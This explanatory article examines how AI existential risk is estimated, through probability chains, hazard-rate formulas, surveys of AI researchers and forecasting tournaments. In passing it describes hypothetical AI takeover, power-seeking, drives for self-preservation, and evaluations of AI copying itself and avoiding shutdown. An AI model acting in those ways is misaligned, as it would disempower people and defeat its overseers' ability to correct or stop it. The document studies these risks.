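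Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics, which preserves people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, and that businesses often multiply the shares of customers who complete each step towards a purchase. But those shares come from counting customers, and there are no past cases of AI disempowering humanity to count. Kaufman also admits that in his first version, the categories of "other" problems added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure, which is the kind of mistake Yudkowsky warned about.

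One way to check for bias is to ask people for the total directly and compare it with the product of their steps. Kokotajlo's direct answer was 65 per cent, against a product of 44 per cent, and the superforecasters' direct answer was 1 per cent, against 0.2 per cent. Both direct answers were higher than the products, as Yudkowsky would predict, but neither gap proves him right. Multiplying the medians of a group can give a different result from taking the median of its members' totals. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 10 and 10 per cent, a second gives them 20 and 90, and a third gives them 90 and 20. Their totals are 1, 18 and 18 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent, but the median for each premise is 20 per cent, and multiplying those medians gives only 4 per cent.

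The objection is a good reason to distrust a low total from a long chain, but a much weaker reason to stop using chains. Because the argument is split into premises, Soares and the superforecasters can argue about what would happen after a serious accident, rather than only compare their totals of 77 per cent and 1 per cent. Soares thinks AI systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone fall in a narrow range of ability, so there may never be such an accident to warn people. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic a fairly compelling example, but pointed to the reaction after the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

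### A formula with two routes to catastrophe

The steps of an argument can also branch into different outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets out four points at which the future could branch. It defines "transformative AI" as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

- *p*₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
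- *p*₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere.
- *p*₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing at that point.
- *p*₄ is the probability that, if its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change or unforeseen harms appear.

Catastrophe can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong, so the formula adds the two routes:

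p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the first route contributes 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25, for a total of about 19. If AI is certain to arrive and the other three are 30, 30 and 50 per cent, the total is about 20 per cent. The totals are almost the same, but the overall chance that AI takes over is 25 per cent in the first case and 30 in the second. In a third case, AI is certain to arrive and has an 80 per cent chance of taking over, but *p*₃ and *p*₄ are only 10 per cent. The total is then about 15 per cent. The most likely outcome, at 65 per cent, is that AI governs well.

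Growiec and Prettner knew of nobody who had asked experts to estimate the four probabilities. They chose values to match figures that well-known people had given for p(doom), and warn readers not to attribute those values to the people. The answers from Carlsmith's reviewers can't be used instead, because his first premise requires less than transformative AI and his later ones divide the argument differently. The formula therefore organises estimates but provides no evidence for them. It also assumes that catastrophe always follows if AI with bad goals takes over, whereas a forecaster might think people had some chance of recovering.

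### Risk per month

A chain of premises gives a total for a whole period but does not show when the danger comes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a *hazard rate*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is:

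P = 1 − e^(−H)

With a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard *H* is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly less than 12 per cent because a catastrophe that has already happened cannot happen for the first time in a later month. The difference is much greater for larger risks. A 75 per cent probability, for example, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

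In *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, criticises a blogger's five-step estimate of 2.6 per cent by using a chain in which humanity has to survive every step. A 99 per cent chance of surviving each year with superintelligent AI may sound reasonable, but it implies a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. Multiplying steps can therefore make disaster look unlikely or likely, depending on whether the steps are those required for disaster or for survival.

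Hazard rates are useful for judging proposed limits, because a limit that sounds strict for one company in one month can allow a very large risk overall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested limiting each leading company to a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe a month. A company at that limit for 30 months would create a total risk of about 26 per cent. If four companies were at the limit for one year and their risks combined in the same way, the total would be about 38 per cent.

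Gan also separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. Slowing development increases the first danger and spreads the second over more months without reducing it, so delay helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, and Gan's model takes its figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. The formula correctly converts these judgements from months to years but does not make them more reliable.

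### What a single chain leaves out

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or nearly all humans according to who, if anyone, intended it. The paper gives no probabilities, but its five categories cover every possible case, so they are useful for checking how many of those cases a chain of steps includes.

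| Who intends to kill? | Example | Do Carlsmith's premises cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots become most of the workers, customers and voters, and solar panels replace farms | Only if AI seeks power in unintended ways |
| A state | Automated drone defences escalate a border conflict into a world war | No |
| Another institution | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen | No |
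| A few individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack with AI in a simulated world | No |
| AI itself | AI systems take over the internet, then use living things as raw material | Yes |

The drones in the second example do what their governments told them to do, and the company and the terrorists use AI as a weapon. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, though these may matter more than the cases he includes. The blogger whom Harms criticises estimated a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, but about 8 per cent for catastrophes that people might cause by using AI in other ways.

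Critch and Tsimerman suggest putting each case in the first category that fits, so that no case counts twice and the probabilities can be added. Someone who gave each of the five categories 3 per cent would get a total of 15 per cent. But the classification leaves out falling birth rates and every future in which people survive but have no power.

Gradual disempowerment only partly fits Carlsmith's premises. He notes that a power-seeking AI could gain influence peacefully, such as by selling useful goods and services. The slow loss of control Christiano describes, in which AI systems eventually seek influence for its own sake, could therefore satisfy all six premises. But in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, AI can do exactly what companies and governments ask while people lose their influence. The fourth premise would then be false, because no system would have sought power in an unintended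 way, and the third might be false too. The damage might not reach a trillion dollars either, since the economy could be booming.

Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI imposes on people, and he allows that humanity might one day be right to share power with AI if it made a fully informed choice to do so. Gradual disempowerment lies between these cases, because people would choose each step without choosing the result. His 5 per cent estimate therefore doesn't cover gradual disempowerment by obedient machines.

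Growiec and Prettner come closer, because their definition of takeover includes people giving up decisions voluntarily to save money or keep up with competitors. But if the AI's goals are good and stay good, they count the result as the best possible future even though people could no longer interfere, a judgment Kulveit and colleagues would not share.

A hazard rate also fits gradual disempowerment poorly, because it requires an event with a date. If a town gradually lost the ability to run its waterworks, nobody could name the month it happened, although a forecaster could choose a marker, such as the retirement of the last trained operator.

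One could build a separate chain for a willing handover. As an illustration, someone might give a 90 per cent chance that AI becomes able to do nearly all work, a 60 per cent chance that people then hand over most important decisions, and a 40 per cent chance that they then cannot take those decisions back. The chance of all three is about 22 per cent. If the person making the estimate is 95 per cent sure that such a world would be an existential catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe by this route is about 21 per cent. If they instead think people would probably live well in that world, and put the chance that it would be a catastrophe at 5 per cent, the overall chance is about 1 per cent.

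## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect estimates from hundreds or thousands of people, but mostly without the kind of reasoning Carlsmith gave for his 5 per cent. The best-known surveys on AI come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that questioned published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In their most quoted result, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. A small change in the question doubled that figure, and one audience at a public talk gave an answer ten times as high.

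### Who answered the AI Impacts surveys

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe their 2022 and 2023 surveys and compare them with the one from 2016. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 responded, or 17 per cent. In 2023 they added four conferences and journals, found email addresses for about 20,000 authors, and offered a $50 reward. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15 per cent.

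To keep the survey short, most questions went to only a random subset of respondents, so most results come from far fewer people than took the survey. In 2016, 259 people answered the main question about when machines would outperform humans, and 167 answered one about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The general question about extinction had 149 answers in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023.

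### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered a question about the overall impact of "high-level machine intelligence". Grace and colleagues define this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than Bengio and colleagues' definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work. Respondents had to assume such machines would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

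Most respondents also received one of three more direct questions about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause named and in whether they had a time limit.

| Question | Cause it names | Time limit | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
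| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Century | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Overall impact | High-level machine intelligence, which respondents must assume will exist | None ("in the long run") | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 per cent to the general question. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. For the overall-impact question, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9 per cent.

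### Why the narrower event got the higher median

The median for the control question was twice the median for the general question, which seems contradictory. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall.

Different people answered the two questions, so the higher median on the control question doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. The medians also exaggerate the difference between the groups. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10 per cent, so a small difference in the share of people choosing each answer can double the median. On the general question, 47 per cent of people answered 10 per cent or more, so the median fell to the next popular answer down, which was 5. On the control question, 51 per cent did so, and the median was 10.

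With groups of this size, a gap of four points would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the 2022 survey had the same two medians, 5 and 10 per cent, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

The wording of the control question may also have raised the estimates. People sometimes judge a specific story more likely than the broader event that contains it because the details make it easier to imagine, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The phrase "human inability to control" AI gives respondents a scenario that they would have to think of themselves when asked about "future AI advances". Some may also have misread the control question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control AI.

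The answers on overall impact are harder to explain. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was only 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the general question, even though respondents had to assume that machines would outperform people at everything, which should make catastrophe more likely, and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction. Those who answered the general question were a random selection of those who answered the overall-impact question, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

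The question format is a more likely cause. People who must divide 100 per cent among five outcomes tend to give something to each, which leaves less for the worst one, whereas a direct question about extinction draws attention to that outcome alone. Some respondents may also have thought permanent disempowerment would be bad but not "extremely bad".

The results therefore can't show whether the typical researcher's estimate is 5 or 10 per cent. Grace and colleagues instead emphasise that, on all four questions, more than half of respondents put the risk at 5 per cent or more, and between 38 and 51 per cent put it at 10 per cent or more. But all four questions mention extinction, so they don't show how many researchers would have thought of it unprompted.

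### Larger effects of wording

Wording had a far larger effect on predictions of when AI would overtake people. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered four particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made full automation seem further away.

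The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who were asked for the number of years until machines had a 50 per cent chance of doing every task gave a combined answer of 17 years, while those who were asked for the probability at fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment on college graduates by Karger and colleagues, in which estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Participants gave much lower estimates if they had first seen the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the AI Impacts surveys did not include such an experiment.

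### What changed between 2016 and 2023

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

The median estimate can stay steady while the share of very worried researchers grows. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 per cent chance rose from 3 per cent in 2016 to 9 per cent in 2022. AI Impacts also warns against reading the median as the share of researchers who expect disaster.

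The mean then fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. This is surprising, because in that time ChatGPT came out and researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may have become less afraid of AI as they used it more. But more than a quarter of those who started the 2022 survey did not finish it, compared with 5 per cent in 2023, so the two groups of respondents may have differed in other ways.

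### What the surveys show about losing control

The three direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't separate the risk of dying out from the risk of surviving without control. A researcher who expects humanity to die out and one who expects it to live on under machine rule could give the same number. Someone who expects a gradual and comfortable loss of influence might not count it at all, because it may not seem as severe as extinction.

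In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent answered "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which resembles rule by a small group. Forty-seven per cent did so for near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless, which resembles the economic part of gradual disempowerment. Misinformation, such as faked videos, ranked highest at 86 per cent. The ratings are not probabilities, because a researcher can be very concerned about an unlikely scenario if it would be terrible.

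AI researchers were asked how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent gave at least an even chance to every trait except taking actions to attain power.

### People who did not answer

About 85 per cent of the people invited to take the 2023 survey did not respond. Among those who answered the general question, 47 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The share among everyone invited would be 7 per cent if none of the non-respondents would have given such an estimate, and 92 per cent if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the answers alone cannot rule them out.

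Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to respond as people contacted overall. These differences probably had little effect on the risk estimates. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 per cent in both industry and academia, and 59 per cent of the highly cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

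Such checks cannot detect a difference in opinion between people with similar careers. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which should have limited this problem. But it also linked to earlier surveys and named some of the researchers running them, so recipients who followed the links could guess that the survey would ask about extinction.

Only about 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that the survey did not mainly attract people with strong views on the subject. It also means most respondents were estimating something they had not thought about very much.

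Those who had thought about it more were more worried. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the problem may make people worry, but worry also makes people think. (An appendix gives a much wider gap. It reports that 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot, and 34 per cent of those who had thought little, gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10 per cent. Those shares are too high to fit the survey's overall figure of 38 per cent.)

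### The critics and Grace's replies

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers said the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and that for some, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not all researchers accept.

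This second objection applies to the overall-impact question but not to the three direct ones, which don't ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist. The assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the overall-impact question produced the lower mean. But if other sceptics declined because of the questions, as Dietterich did, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

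Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, what the AI could do, or when. He thought such vague ideas distracted people from more urgent problems. The questions are vague enough that if two people both answer 5 per cent, one may be thinking of a rogue machine and the other of a war. More detail would not necessarily help. The control question was slightly more specific than the general one, but its answers were higher without being more informative.

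Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question, though not to the exclusion of other topics. The 2023 survey also had questions about misinformation, inequality and unfair bias.

Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace said it was hard to answer a criticism of who she and her colleagues are, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. The survey questions are public, so readers can judge the wording for themselves, which makes the funding matter less.

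Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who specialise in that field might well have answered differently. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspected that the survey attracted more junior people. It did, but seniority made little difference to the answers.

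Dietterich's best objection is that most respondents do not analyse the risk carefully and do not have to justify their predictions. Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole survey would take about 16 minutes, whereas Carlsmith wrote a long report to defend six probabilities. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI rather than forecasting, and that there are no established methods for making such judgements well. The average of many rough guesses can be accurate when the errors cancel out, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. But errors don't cancel out if most people make the same one, for example because they have all worked in a field where progress used to be slow.

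### Two camps, and concepts few had heard of

Later studies have tried to find out why researchers disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academic researchers. The sample included few safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

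Field found that beliefs about AI risk tend to cluster into two views. On the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and the catastrophic risks are exaggerated. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

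| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

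The camps overlap. Since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought people overstate them, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a risk is real and still think that others exaggerate it.

Both camps focus mainly on how a machine would behave. In the argument from dependence, a tool without goals can still become too disruptive to switch off, as the waterworks software did. Someone could accept every claim on the "tool" side except the one about switching off, and still expect people to lose control.

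Field also found that many experts didn't know basic terms of AI safety, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

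Field suggests that many sceptics may not have read the arguments. It is equally possible that researchers who were already worried sought them out, or that others had met the ideas, found them unconvincing and forgotten the names. Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that ignorance is the main cause. Respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI, including a passage from Joy's essay, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents' views hardly changed after reading any of them. However, only 87 people got past this part, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested the effect of reading a short text, which is different from knowing the literature.

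### What researchers mention when nobody prompts them

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a UCL survey in which over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. According to the article, computer scientists were among the first to raise the alarm about AI, and many of them concentrated on a long-term threat to human existence. The article says the survey found "a very different story" and suggests that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat.

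This is consistent with the AI Impacts surveys. Someone can believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. When people answer an open question, they name the worries they think of first, and these may not include an outcome to which they would give a 5 per cent chance if asked about it directly.

The answers to the open question indicate that most researchers are not constantly thinking about extinction, though the median of 5 per cent alone might suggest otherwise. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation also values the answers as evidence of researchers' present concerns, not as predictions.

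### Choosing who to ask

Researchers who work on powerful AI, or on its dangers, express much more worry than AI researchers in general. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would advance faster than institutions could adapt, and in six, that people would lose their jobs or relevance.

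The figure of 20 out of 25 does not show what share of AI researchers hold this view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had published on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They wanted to learn people's reasons, and they make no claim about a consensus.

In these interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that does AI research, and said their managers encouraged them to discuss the risks. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and some said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail, while sceptics said that companies have investors to impress. Several people also noted that believers tend to leave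 universities for the companies. The AI Impacts surveys reached relatively few industry researchers, and probably very few from these companies.

In February 2026, ahead of a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 people estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. Most of these people had chosen their work because they thought the risk was serious, so a high median was very likely. The results include only people who agreed to share their answers.

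Even these specialists disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. As a group, the specialists also worried about people misusing AI that obeys them, and 43 of the 59 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing a small group from using AI to take power.

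The most extreme figures come from a self-selected audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares, whose own estimate from Carlsmith's premises was over 70 per cent, gave a talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before and after the talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience the AI Impacts survey's general question, adding an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the 60 to 80 per cent range.

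Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was already about ten times that of the AI researchers, a larger gap than the changes the talk produced. The added instruction, the broad answer ranges, and more than two years of AI progress may each account for part of this. The rest comes from the kind of people who choose to attend a talk on a book with that title. Among the ten people who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. This was the only group in which no estimate rose, but ten people are too few to show a pattern.

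A second question isolates the effect of self-selection better, because different groups answered it with the same wording. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed in a 2024 survey, and 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The audience and the undergraduates were recruited around the same university but differed by more than 50 percentage points, although some of the gap may reflect their different ages and the two years between the surveys.

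| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2019 | An extremely bad outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | 2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| Those in 2023 who had thought about it a lot | The same | 9% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
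| Audience before the Harvard talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies are largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

The 2019 figure comes from a survey by Zhang and colleagues that Grace and colleagues cite. It went to authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022, so a different research team got a lower answer from much the same population. (Superforecasters, in a tournament held in 2022, gave extinction alone a median of 0.38 per cent.)

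The safety leaders' median was five times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, and differences in wording cannot explain the gap. The leaders estimated the chance of catastrophe before 2100, while the researchers had no deadline, and a deadline can only lower the probability. The gap must come from differences between the two groups, from what happened between 2023 and 2026, or from both. Comparing the groups doesn't show which is right. Safety specialists have thought about the question much more than most other AI researchers and know the arguments better, but they are also the people whom those arguments persuaded, and they are more committed to a conclusion.

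### Support for slowing down

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current rate and 39 per cent a faster one.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers had reasons to change their minds in the three years after the 2023 survey, but the apparently large shift may also reflect a difference in the questions. The 2023 survey asked about AI progress in general, and a person could want faster progress in medical AI while wanting the leading companies to slow down. The respondents may also have differed,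 which can affect the results more than the date does.

Support for slowing down AI development doesn't show how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent may support a slowdown because they consider that risk far too high, while another who puts it at 20 per cent may oppose one because they expect less careful developers to take the lead. Others may want to give workers and governments more time to adapt, without considering extinction at all.

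## Forecasting panels and tournaments

Forecasting panels and tournaments require more of participants than the AI Impacts surveys did. Participants usually write down their reasons, read the reasons of people who disagree, and revise their estimates. Some organisers also pay for accuracy and check the forecasts once the outcomes are known. These procedures can catch careless guesses and misread questions, but they have done little to narrow the disagreement between people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who don't.

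### Paying people to be accurate

To reward accuracy, an organiser needs a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster thinks a bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing. If she answers 70 per cent, she scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails, for an expected score of 0.21. If she answers 100 per cent, she scores 0 if it passes and 1 if it fails, for an expected score of 0.30.

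Scoring forecasts by their squared error hardly works for human extinction. If humanity survives until 2100, someone who gave extinction a 3 per cent chance will score 0.0009, and someone who gave it 0.38 per cent will score 0.00001. That difference is too small to reward, the organiser would have to wait until 2100 to measure it, and nobody could collect a prize if humanity died out.

One substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will answer and the organiser rewards those who come closest. This gives forecasters a reason to understand people who disagree with them, and the organiser can score the answers at once. People who do well at it also tend to do well on short-range questions. But it measures how well forecasters know other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

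### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022. The institute lists 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The experts' fields were particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

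The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read other teams' reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share good arguments.

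In one forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to lead the two groups to agree on good estimates, but months of debate and millions of written words barely narrowed the gap.

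A possible reason is that the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators, even though extinction from AI was their largest long-range disagreement. Someone who revises their expectations for next year's AI models may therefore have no reason to change their forecasts for 2100.

### A search for evidence that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute next recruited 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. This gap is far wider than in the tournament, partly because the organisers chose people who disagreed and partly because an existential catastrophe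 includes more than extinction.

Together they looked for *cruxes*, which in this project meant questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. One of the strongest was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

A good crux is hard to find because its answer has to be both uncertain and important. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will show these abilities by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15 per cent. A sceptic thinks the chance is one in ten, and would raise an estimate of 0.12 per cent to 1 per cent if AI showed the abilities, or lower it to about 0.02 per cent if it didn't. Both would be responding sensibly to the evidence,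 but they would be 39 percentage points apart in the first case and 15 in the second.

In the project, neither group moved much towards the other. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes could be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by about 1 point.

The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave 30 per cent and the median concerned participant 40, so looking only at the 2100 estimates would greatly exaggerate how much their views of AI differed. Most sceptics expected people to have much more time to respond, and they wanted stronger evidence before giving a high probability to something that has never happened.

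### Who saw AI progress coming

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. This weakens a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, which is that they are better forecasters.

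Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

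Forecasters have begun to adjust their AI timelines. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public roughly once a month. It began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth wave, in April and May 2026.

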